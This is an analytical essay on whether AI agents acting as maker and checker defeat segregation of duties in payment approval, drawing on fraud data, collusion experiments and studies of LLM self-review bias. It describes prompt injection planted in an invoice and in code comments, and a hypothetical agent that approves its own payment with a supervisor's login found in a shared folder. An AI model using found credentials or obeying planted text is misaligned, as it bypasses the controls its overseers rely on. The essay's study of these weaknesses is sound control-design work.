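# Whether one AI agent acting in two roles defeats segregation of duties

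## What does segregation of duties assume about the people in the roles?

Segregation of duties is an internal control that organisations use to catch errors and deter fraud. It divides a sensitive process so that no single party can both carry out an action and approve or conceal it. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, and the employee who holds the cash does not keep the cash book. The control comes from accounting, but security managers also apply it to computer systems, so that one person cannot both write a change to a program and put it into service.

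Software companies now propose AI agents for these roles. In an AI agent, a language model chooses steps and acts through tools such as a payment system. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for its cloud customers cites financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Whether two such agents count as two parties depends on what segregation of duties assumes about the people who would otherwise fill the roles.

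### Four duties, and the bank's two roles

Accountants usually keep four duties apart. Authorising means approving a transaction. Custody means holding the asset, which can be cash, stock or the power to release money from a bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciling means comparing the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement. SAP's *Segregation of Duties*, a help page from the business software company, describes an ideal system in which a different employee performs each duty. Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties* prescribes the same split for the college's finance staff.

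Lists of duties to separate vary a little. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written for federal managers, separates authorising, processing and recording, reviewing, and handling the related assets. University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists only three duties but gives the clearest reason for separating them, which is that no employee "or group of employees" should be able both to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of their work. A cashier who also keeps the books can take money and then write an entry that explains the gap. If the cashier had only one of these duties, a theft would leave a trace for somebody else to find.

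*Segregation of duties*, guidance from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, applies the same reasoning in specific rules. Employees who create and maintain supplier records cannot also process invoices, since anyone who did both could invent a supplier and pay it. Employees who order goods cannot confirm their delivery in the accounting system.

Banks often reduce segregation of duties to two roles, a maker who prepares an action and a checker who approves or rejects it. Citi calls this dual approval and recommends it to business customers. It requires two separate people, with the checker held to the same level of authentication as the maker, and lets customers set up to nine levels of approval for large or sensitive payments. Citi's CitiDirect BE platform requires dual approval for changes to user profiles and entitlements. The bank gives no reason for this, but an obvious one is that an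 employee who could create users alone could create a checker.

Payment software can enforce only part of segregation of duties. Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, a page on the company's bank payments product, states that "another user with the requisite rights" must authorise every operation. The software identifies users by their accounts, so it can compare two account names and refuse the approval when they match. It cannot establish from the names that two people are using the accounts, that the checker looked at the payment, or that the two did not collude, so the organisation relies on facts about its staff for these.

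### What has to be true of the maker and the checker

The example from here on is a single payment. A known supplier sends a company an invoice for 100 units at $482 each, $48,200 in total, and the supplier's bank account has just changed. The maker enters a payment to the new account. The checker finds the payment in a queue and must approve or reject it.

To do that properly, the checker needs to know that the company ordered and received 100 units, that $482 is the agreed price, and that the new account belongs to the supplier. The checker can confirm the quantity and price from the purchase order and delivery note. The account is harder to confirm, because if an impostor sent the notice of the new account, the impostor may also have written the invoice, and the documents in the file would all match. The checker has to go outside the file, for instance by calling the supplier on a number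 the company held before the change.

The checker's approval adds protection only if the checker and the maker are distinct parties, each forms their own judgment, each is separately accountable for their actions, and colluding is difficult and risky for them. Written rules tend to state only the first condition, but the $48,200 can go to a thief if any one of them fails.

Suppose the supervisor who checks payments goes on leave and gives the clerk her password. The clerk enters the payment, logs in again as the supervisor and approves it. The log shows two users and a complete approval, although only one person handled the invoice. The Serious Fraud Office advises organisations to analyse user permissions for individuals who can complete several functions. Such an analysis finds accounts with too many rights, so it does not detect a borrowed password.

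Now suppose the supervisor is at her desk and honest, but has forty payments to clear by five o'clock. The clerk has attached a note saying "new account confirmed with supplier". He did phone, but he called the number on the impostor's letter. The supervisor sees that 100 times 482 is 48,200, reads the note and approves the payment. She has relied on the clerk's judgment about the account instead of forming her own. A more careful supervisor could study the whole file, reach her own conclusion and still repeat his mistake if the company had taught them both that a letterhead and a signature are enough proof of a new account. An independent judgment therefore requires some difference in evidence, knowledge or method that gives the checker a chance of seeing what the maker missed.

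A lack of separate answerability is harder to notice. In some offices the maker takes the blame for every bad payment and nobody has asked a checker to explain an approval in years, so the checker risks nothing by approving. In others the checker reports to the maker, who tells her to get the invoice through before the supplier stops deliveries. She may approve it even though she has seen the problem with the account. The Serious Fraud Office advises organisations to confirm that nobody can override or bypass the separation "even when pressure or coercion is applied". A checker needs her own reasons to refuse a payment and enough standing to do so.

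Last, the clerk and the supervisor may agree to send the $48,200 to an account they control and split it. They are two different people, both know the payment is fraudulent, and each would have to answer for it if it were discovered. GAO acknowledges in its standards that separating duties cannot absolutely prevent override of controls, because two or more employees can act together.

Such agreements are common in the frauds that come to light. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collected 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 49% of the cases involved two or more perpetrators, and losses rose with the number of perpetrators.

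| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get round controls together. That is plausible, but large schemes may also need more people. The figures do not separate out makers who recruited their checkers, since the accomplices included other employees (48%), vendors (29%) and customers (11%). The data also exclude undiscovered frauds.

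Segregation of duties relies on the risks and drawbacks of collusion to deter people, because it cannot rely on collusion being rare. A clerk who wants his supervisor's help has to reveal the plan to her, give up part of the money and then depend on her silence. Any colleague he approaches may report him. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

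### What changes when an agent takes a role

Software has long been part of payment approval. A typical application control, a check built into business software, matches an invoice to an order and stops the payment when they differ. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less susceptible to human error. There is no need to ask whether such a check forms its own judgment, because it gives the same result for the same input. An auditor can test it on a few cases and rely on it until someone changes the program.

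An agent does not fit that description. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, an article for the consultancy PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) argue that companies built their controls on the assumption that humans perform actions, systems enforce rules and auditors review logs. They point out that agents can behave differently from one run to the next when the inputs or context change. Given the $48,200 invoice, an agent may look up the order, search the mailbox for the notice of the new account, decide that the notice is convincing and prepare the payment, though nobody specified those steps. In that respect it does a clerk's work. Whether it also meets the conditions that a clerk and a supervisor meet is a separate question, which requires defining a few terms.

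A model is the trained network behind an agent, and many agents can run on the same model. An instance is one running session of a model, with its own instructions and working history. A copy is a second instance of the same model, started separately and without the first one's history. The context is the text available to an instance when it decides: its instructions, the documents it has opened, and the steps it has already taken. An instance has only its context and what the model learned in training to go on. If the maker's note about the telephone call is in the checker's context, it can sway the approval. The checker cannot use the supplier's old telephone number if that number is not in its context and its tools cannot retrieve it.

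An orchestrator is the program or agent that starts other agents, gives them tasks and passes results between them. The operator is the person who sets an agent to work and can direct it. Acciarri and Sullivan use a scenario about an unnamed technology company to show why the orchestrator matters. Separate agents handle sales, revenue entries, purchasing and pay, and each agent's permissions pass every review. For nine months no control flags anything. Then a manual analysis of margins finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned. The deals had gone unnoticed because nobody had looked at the chain as a whole. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how reviewers can clear every account and still miss what the accounts do in combination.

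Each condition on the maker and the checker is harder to apply to agents than to people. Employers could check that the two were distinct by counting employees. Agents can be counted by account, instance, model or operator, and the counts can differ. For example, two accounts may belong to two instances of one model under one operator.

The same difficulty applies to judgment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a checker can share the maker's blind spots when it uses the same model, context, retrieved evidence and objective. Changing one of these leaves the others in place, so a different model may still work from the same incomplete record. The paper adds that a human reviewer can have the same problem if they see only a summary written by the acting agent. Of the 63 published artifacts on agent systems that the paper surveys, 40 clearly included some mediation of the agent's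 tools, but only four clearly showed that the checker was independent. These counts cover only what was published, so some of the systems may separate their checkers better than the documents show.

Some designers separate the roles strictly and are careful about what they claim for the separation. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a reviewing agent receives the exact, unalterable output of a working agent and can accept or reject it but not edit it. In the invoice example, this would guarantee that any payment the checker approves is the one the maker prepared, with the same amount and account number. The paper expressly does not present the review as statistically independent human judgment, and it notes that the reviewer can still misjudge an item even when the system guarantees which item is under review.

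*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software that agents write, offers a more systematic account of what independence means for agents. It adapts three dimensions from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification. Technical independence requires that the checker not share the maker's conversation, reasoning or working materials; it may also run on a different model. Managerial independence requires that the maker's orchestration loop not start, configure or stop the checker. Incentive independence requires that the checker's objective not depend on the maker's success, since a checker rewarded for getting payments through has the same incentive as the agent that prepared them. The scheme covers judgment well and collusion in part. It does not make the checking agent answerable for a wrong approval, and it leaves a human to decide whether the evidence suffices.

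*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an industry analysis that overstates the difference between people and agents. It says the control works because a human cannot approve their own request, whereas "Agents can, by routing through each other." A clerk with a borrowed password can also approve their own request. But the clerk has to obtain the password first, and a clerk who wants an accomplice has to risk asking a colleague. Passing a message from one agent to another is an ordinary step in many systems, and it is not obvious what would pose a similar risk for agents.

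### The arrangements to compare

A company that wants agents to handle the $48,200 invoice can fill the two roles in several ways:

- One instance in both roles. A single session prepares the payment and then, on a new instruction, approves it, with everything it wrote as maker still in its context.
- Two copies of one model. The checker starts afresh and receives the invoice and the proposed payment, without the maker's working history.
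- Two agents on different models. The checker runs on a network that another developer may have trained, though it may read the same documents as the maker.
- Several agents under one orchestrator. Each agent has its own account and permissions, while one program starts them, words their tasks and carries the maker's output to the checker.
- One person operating both agents. The agents may differ in every technical respect, but the same employee can direct the maker and the checker.

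These arrangements overlap in practice. A company might run two copies of one model under a single orchestrator, with one employee in charge of the whole system. The payment log would still show a maker, a checker and an approval.

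## Does the control exist to catch errors or to deter fraud?

Organisations use segregation of duties both to catch errors and to deter fraud, but a checker needs different qualities for each. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office describes it as a control that "targets internal fraud". Yet the risks the office lists for organisations without the control include employees falling for spoofing, where a stranger's message appears to come from a trusted source. An employee deceived this way has made an error rather than committed fraud, and a second person might have noticed it.

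A checker can catch the maker's errors only if the two go wrong on different items. Deterring fraud requires a checker who might refuse or report a dishonest maker, and who has something to lose by joining in. Two clerks who trust the same letterhead will miss the same forgeries, even if each would report the other for stealing. An accountant who is good at catching honest mistakes but would sign anything for a tenth of the money gives the company no protection against a dishonest clerk.

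### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose the maker gets a share p of invoices wrong, and the checker would get a share q of the same invoices wrong, either by approving a bad payment or by rejecting a good one. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share pq of the invoices. In practice some invoices are harder than others, and a forged letter that fools one clerk is more likely to fool the next.

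The coefficient φ (phi) measures how far the errors are correlated. It is 0 when they coincide only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always coincide. The share of invoices on which both fail is

pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term pq is the overlap due to chance, and the rest is the extra overlap due to shared weaknesses. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to any maker and checker, human or software, whatever makes their errors coincide.

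If the maker and the checker each fail on 5% of 10,000 invoices, the maker gets 500 wrong. When their failures are independent, both fail on 25 invoices (pq = 0.0025). A correlation (φ) of 0.4 between their failures adds another 190 (0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.019), so 215 wrong invoices get past the checker.

| φ | Errors that escape | Errors the checker stops | Good payments wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
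| 0 | 25 | 475 | 475 |
| 0.4 | 215 | 285 | 285 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, with 500 wrong answers out of 10,000, but she stops 95% of the maker's errors when φ is 0 and only 57% when it is 0.4. A checker who got 20% of invoices wrong, independently of the maker, would do better than the 57%, letting only 100 errors through. However, she would also stop 1,900 good payments, causing delays.

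The last column of the table shows that a checker who shares the maker's weaknesses raises fewer false alarms, and at φ = 1 she never disagrees with the maker. A manager who sees few rejected payments therefore can't tell whether the makers are careful or the checker is repeating their mistakes. To find out, someone has to give maker and checker items with known answers and compare which ones each gets wrong. Researchers can measure φ for two language models the same way.

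A single φ also averages over very different mistakes. The maker and checker may rarely make the same arithmetic error but nearly always accept the same forged letter, and the $48,200 loss comes from the forged letter.

The formula is least useful against a dishonest maker, because he can choose which invoices to falsify. A clerk who has learned that his supervisor opens attachments only for payments above $50,000 can submit a false invoice for $48,200. Her record on ordinary invoices is little evidence that she would catch it. Preventing the fraud then depends on whether the clerk thinks the attempt is worth the risk.

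### The arithmetic of deterrence

The usual economic model of this choice goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. As Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, summarise it, people weigh the profit from cheating against the likelihood of getting caught and the punishment they would then expect. Let G be the gain, S the sanction expressed in money, and d the probability of detection. A thief who escapes keeps G. A thief who gets caught loses G and suffers S. The expected profit is

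(1−d)G − dS

and it turns negative once d exceeds G/(G+S).

For the invoice, G is $48,200. Let S be $300,000, to cover the clerk's lost salary, his legal costs and the value he puts on avoiding a conviction. The threshold is then 48,200/348,200, or 13.8%. If the clerk believes his chance of getting caught is higher than that, he expects to lose more from the fraud than he gains.

The threshold depends heavily on the sanction the clerk faces. It rises to 49% with a sanction of $50,000 and reaches 100% with none. Without a sanction, no realistic chance of detection would make the fraud unprofitable, which is a problem if an AI agent cannot be sanctioned.

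Sanctions are uncertain even after a fraud is discovered. In ACFE's 2026 data, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, 54% of the cases were referred to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction. S should therefore be an average over these outcomes, not the worst of them.

Needing an accomplice can deter fraud by raising the risk of getting caught. Suppose an auditor would catch the clerk 5% of the time. If he acts alone, he can expect to come out about $30,800 ahead. If he needs his supervisor's approval and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would report him for asking, his total risk rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, and he can no longer expect to profit.

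He would also have to share the money. An even split leaves him $24,100 and lowers his threshold to 7.4%, so a 2.6% chance of being reported is enough to deter him. These figures assume that he suffers the full sanction for proposing the fraud. That is probably too harsh, since a clerk whose supervisor reports him before any money moves may lose his job without being charged. If she refuses without reporting him, he suffers nothing, but the payment stops.

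All of this depends on whether the clerk believes the supervisor might say no or tell someone, not on how well she reads invoices. She has reasons to do either, because her own job and reputation are at stake.

People do not follow the model exactly. In a bribery game run by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), corrupt pairs faced a small chance of being excluded from the experiment without pay. The threat significantly reduced corruption, although participants typically underestimated the chance of discovery. Other people commit fraud even when they have a lot to lose. ACFE's investigators found no earlier fraud charge or conviction for 88% of the perpetrators in their cases, so most of them were risking a clean record.

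### How well do human checkers do?

Human checkers overlook errors, and some help the maker steal. An accomplice at the supplier can also defeat an honest and careful checker. If the supplier's bookkeeper is part of the scheme, the supervisor can call the old telephone number, as she should, and still be told that the new bank account is genuine. In ACFE's cases, median losses were higher when perpetrators colluded with vendors ($240,000) or customers ($372,000) than with other employees ($200,000).

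ACFE's cases cannot show how well segregation of duties deters fraud, because they don't include people who decided against it, such as a clerk who would have had to involve his supervisor. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving individuals and pairs the same temptation to cheat and counting how often each group does.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the rule that two people must approve a decision. In the experiment, 192 participants in Munich played a bribery game of ten rounds. In each round, one player could send a bribe to an official, and the experimenter tripled it. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do nothing, or accept it and return the favour at a small personal cost and a larger cost to outsiders.

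In some groups a single official decided, and in others two officials had to decide together. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange messages. The corrupt deal failed unless both agreed to it, so either official could block it.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs completed it 47% of the time when each official received a full bribe, and 42% when they had to split one. Schickora had noted that if the two officials decided independently, the probability of a deal would be the product of their separate probabilities, or about 6% if each agreed a quarter of the time. The pq in the error formula relies on the same assumption of independence, which did not hold here either.

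The officials' discussions help explain why. When one official initially opposed the deal, the pair still went ahead in 72.6% of cases with full bribes and 52.7% with shared ones. Of the 132 statements Schickora counted in their messages, more than half argued for a strategy that would earn the officials more from the briber over time, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

These percentages are a poor guide to fraud in an accounts department. A deal also counted as failed if the official took the bribe and did nothing, so the lower figure for single officials partly reflects officials who cheated the briber, not honest ones. More importantly, the experiment left out much of what would worry the clerk. Both officials received the offer automatically, so neither had to reveal a plan to a colleague. Neither could report the other, and a small fixed fee represented the risk of punishment.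 The experiment is still strong evidence that a veto offers little protection when both people profit from the deal and can talk each other into it.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Together with Schickora's result, this suggests that adding a person can increase or reduce corruption, depending on the incentives and the setting.

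How a checker is paid may matter as much as her power to veto. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) paired participants in Germany for a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise both earned nothing. The second player was much like a checker, since neither player earned anything unless the second reported a match.

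Honest pairs would have matched about 3.3 times in 20 rounds. The actual pairs reported 16.3 matches on average, and half of the second players reported a match in every round. People who played both roles alone also lied, but they reported only 11.0 matches, so adding a second person increased the lying.

Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player a fixed €1 a round, whether or not the numbers matched. Reported matches fell to 8.3, about half the earlier figure but still well above what honest reporting would produce. Fixing the first player's pay instead had a statistically similar effect, even though only the second player could complete a match. A company that pays its checker a flat salary but rewards the maker for every payment that goes through may therefore have solved only part of the problem.

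Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain and found the same main result. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that Wouda and colleagues also found the pattern, though the effect was smaller. In all of these games the rolls were private and nobody could get caught, so d was zero.

Most of this literature has the same limitation. Leib and colleagues pooled data from 10,923 participants across 123 experimental treatments, none of which imposed sanctions for lying. Group members lied more when their partners lied and as the task went on. They lied less when lying harmed third parties, and less in field studies than in laboratories. These studies tell us about the temptation to lie, but they cannot show how much of it remains when a clerk could lose his job.

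*Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) describes the clerk's difficulty more closely. It begins with a bank cashier who wants to swindle an employer that requires two approvals. The cashier has to find a colleague who is willing to cheat and will not report the plan, and then has to trust this proven cheat not to take all the money.

In their experiment, groups of six played 30 rounds in which two partners could cheat the experimenter together but also had an incentive to betray each other. Participants who could see the whole group's past reports could sustain dishonest partnerships. Those who knew only about their current partner collaborated poorly and often betrayed each other. Participants who had cheated more in earlier tasks on their own were also less trustworthy partners.

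This supports the idea that needing an accomplice is a real obstacle, at least between people who know little about each other. It is a weaker obstacle for a clerk and a supervisor who have shared an office for ten years. The strength of human segregation of duties therefore varies a good deal, and a fair comparison would measure agents against that uneven record rather than against two perfectly independent and honest employees.

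### What fraud means when an agent holds a role

The ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's occupation for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. This definition fits a clerk who diverts a payment but fits an agent poorly, because the agent does not draw a salary or spend the $48,200. An agent can still take part in a fraud, or do something that a company would want the same control to stop.

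The simplest case is a person who uses the agent to steal. An employee directs one agent to prepare a payment to his own account and another to approve it. The deterrence inequality still applies, but to him rather than the agents. If the checking agent does whatever he tells it, he no longer runs the 10% risk that a supervisor will report him. In the earlier example, his chance of getting caught drops from 14.5% back to 5% and he keeps the whole sum, so the fraud is profitable again.

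An outsider can also manipulate the agent. The impostor who sent notice of the supplier's new bank account might add a line to the invoice saying that the finance department has already verified the account and that the payment should go out today. This attack, called prompt injection, succeeds if the agent treats the planted text as an instruction. The company cannot dismiss the impostor and may never identify him, so it has to rely mainly on catching the bad payment.

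The arithmetic of errors applies here too, except that an attacker writes the text to mislead whoever reads it, whereas ordinary mistakes are scattered across the invoices. If the maker and the checker read the same invoice, one line may mislead both. Their errors could be much more strongly correlated on such invoices than on ordinary ones, and a test on ordinary invoices would not reveal this.

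Finally, an agent may exceed its authority without anyone committing fraud. Suppose its operator tells it to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The agent finds one payment awaiting approval and releases it with a supervisor's login that it found in a shared folder. Even if the supplier is genuine, the amount is correct and nobody has gained improperly, the agent has both carried out and approved the payment.

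A clerk who did this would face discipline even if every figure was right, and knowing that would stop most clerks from trying it. The company cannot assume that the same threat restrains an agent. It must either keep the agent from reaching the login or ensure that another party will notice the release and can reverse it.

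## Can a model check its own work, in the same session or through a copy?

The two simplest ways to fill both roles with agents are to let the session that prepared a payment approve it, or to have a copy of the model approve it.

Programmers already use agents to check agents' work on a large scale. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written on GitHub. AI products reviewed 248,641 of them, including 208,145 reviewed by the same product that wrote them. However, two sessions of one product may run on different models, and people may have reviewed the same changes. A review also need not include approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them, while GitHub's reviewer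 agent can approve pull requests.

### How the history carries a mistake into the check

A session's working history contains the maker's conclusions as well as its evidence. With the $48,200 invoice, the agent reads the letter about the new bank account, finds it convincing and writes "new account confirmed" in its notes. That line is still in the context when the review begins. It only restates the letter and adds no evidence, but the agent now has a settled answer to the question that matters, whether the new account is genuine, and may spend the review checking the arithmetic instead.

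An agent can also lose track of where a claim came from. In *XYEval* (2026), agents given misleading suggestions by a user sometimes restated them as their own ideas, writing "I think" where "the user suggested" would have been accurate. Both models used this first-person phrasing more than twice as often when the suggestion was misleading. An agent could adopt an impostor's claim about a bank account as its own belief in the same way.

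*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Either they lacked the knowledge to see the mistake, or they had it and did not use it. A fresh session can help only in the second case.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two explanations by putting the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as the share of the model's success on user errors that disappears when the errors seem to be its own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in user messages would correct only 28 of the same 100 in its own answers.

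The models therefore often had the knowledge needed to correct their errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that rarely include self-correction. Reasoning models learn from examples with many more corrections, which is a reason to expect newer models to do better, although Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, still had a blind spot of 41.4%.

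Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with nine models in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and, in some versions, also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated this way, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected wrong arithmetic 53% of the time when it appeared only in its own reasoning and 93% of the time when a user's message repeated it.

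Part of that gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, since the comparison version did not repeat the claim. Each combination also used only 30 problems. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. A checker who works out the right account number but leaves the wrong one in the payment has still failed.

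### The same action, judged as the model's own

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the approval step itself. The study used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included writing code and using tools such as an email account. The models then rated the correctness or risk of an action, or decided whether to approve it.

The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model saw it in a user's message in a new session. In a second version, the action appeared in the model's own previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced and rated the action in a single response. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

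For code, they used real software bugs with tests that show whether a proposed fix, called a patch, works. They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

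| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New session | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Next message, same session | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the bias was most harmful on the patches that a checker should stop, even though an AUROC of 0.89 still sounds respectable.

In another test, the researchers planted instructions to write insecure code in program files, disguised as comments from the software's maintainers. They kept only the cases in which the agent complied, then asked the model whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. The result therefore applies to cases where an attacker has already fooled the maker, which is when a company most needs the checker.

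Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Ratings changed in the opposite direction five to ten times less often. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated code did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. It was strongest when a model judged work it had just produced, and in the coding tests it often vanished when the work came from another model. On patches the model had not written, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. An auditor who tests a self-approving agent with already prepared invoices could therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work. The test is fair only if the agent prepares the test payments itself.

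These experiments used short, simple tasks, none of them in accounts payable. The effect varied between models and was weaker and less consistent on general questions than on code. All ten models date from August 2025 or earlier. Chen and colleagues' later test supports the idea that a claim's position matters, but it also used older models. The size of the bias in the agents companies are deploying in late 2026 remains uncertain.

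Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its transcript into a new context before judging them. A follow-up question in the same session is simple to build and can reuse text the system has already processed, but that saving is trivial for an approval worth $48,200.

### Does it matter if the checker knows who the maker was?

Hiding who wrote a piece of work would probably not stop a model from going easy on its own, because naming the model as the author did not by itself produce the bias. Khullar and colleagues told models in a new session that they had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier output.

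In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models judged sets of story ingredients, such as characters and events, on a seven-point scale. The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the label "another language model", regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

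The two results conflict less than they appear to. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, while half a point out of ten is about 5%. Khullar and colleagues treated a difference of that size as small beside the effect of the history, and Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to show that it was not due to chance. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores. They did not test tasks with a correct answer, such as whether a bank account belongs to a supplier. A company may as well leave out the author's name, but doing so does not replace a new session.

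Self-attribution bias also differs from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text that resembles its own over other text. Self-preference could persist in a fresh session, because a copy writes like the maker and might find the maker's reasoning unusually persuasive. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models could recognise their own writing, and those better at recognising it favoured it more.

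Recent work suggests that much of the self-preference measured in model judges has causes other than favouritism. A judge that cannot tell which answer to a hard question is better will make mistakes, and those that favour its own answer look like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty, although some evidence of bias remained. When Chae and colleagues removed the author labels, most judges still scored their own selections higher. After the researchers controlled for quality and strictness, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the average difference fell to 0.003 points. A preference for the maker's writing is therefore probably a minor problem when a copy checks payments.

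### What a fresh session leaves in place

A copy of the model in a fresh session does not have the maker's history, but it has the same gaps in knowledge and often receives the same instructions and documents. If the model learned in training that a letterhead and a signature make a letter trustworthy, the copy will also treat such a letter as trustworthy.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, measured the effect of the fresh start. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and the same model then reviewed them in four ways. The table's last column, F1, combines the two columns before it and is high only when both are high.

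| Review by the same model | Planted errors found | Findings that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session. Its lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Every method missed more than 70% of the errors.

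This is weak evidence in either direction. Song worked alone and could not verify the records of one of the three rounds of same-session review. Without that round, the fresh session's advantage over a single self-review was no longer statistically significant. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) mainly compares fresh sessions with different models. It also reports that two fresh reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, so copies do not all miss the same things.

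Planted errors also don't test the main worry about a copy, which is that it will repeat a mistake the maker made naturally. Tsui tested this with errors that models had made on mathematics and factual questions and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented as outside text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

In the earlier example, the maker got 500 of 10,000 invoices wrong. A copy that caught mistakes at Tsui's rates would catch 22 to 54 of them and let about 450 to 480 through. If the copy also failed on 5% of invoices overall, the correlation (φ) between its failures and the maker's would be about 0.9. An equally accurate checker with independent errors would let 25 through.

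That calculation should not be used as a forecast for payments, because Tsui's models had to answer a question that contained an error and were not asked to audit it. The new-session result from Khullar and colleagues is far more encouraging, because models asked to rate their own patches as outside material separated good from bad almost perfectly. But those patches were attempts at well-defined repairs, and the model could examine the code for faults, whereas an invoice with a forged letter may contain no visible fault. A copy's value depends heavily on whether the model can recognise the mistake from the material it is given, and a company would have to measure that on its own payments.

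### A manager on the same model

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices and repeatedly gave staff unwise discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

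The manager refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers, but it authorised about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Over the same period, the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which both gave up all the revenue from a sale, so some of the leniency had shifted to refunds and credits. Anthropic concluded that the shops may have started making money in spite of the manager.

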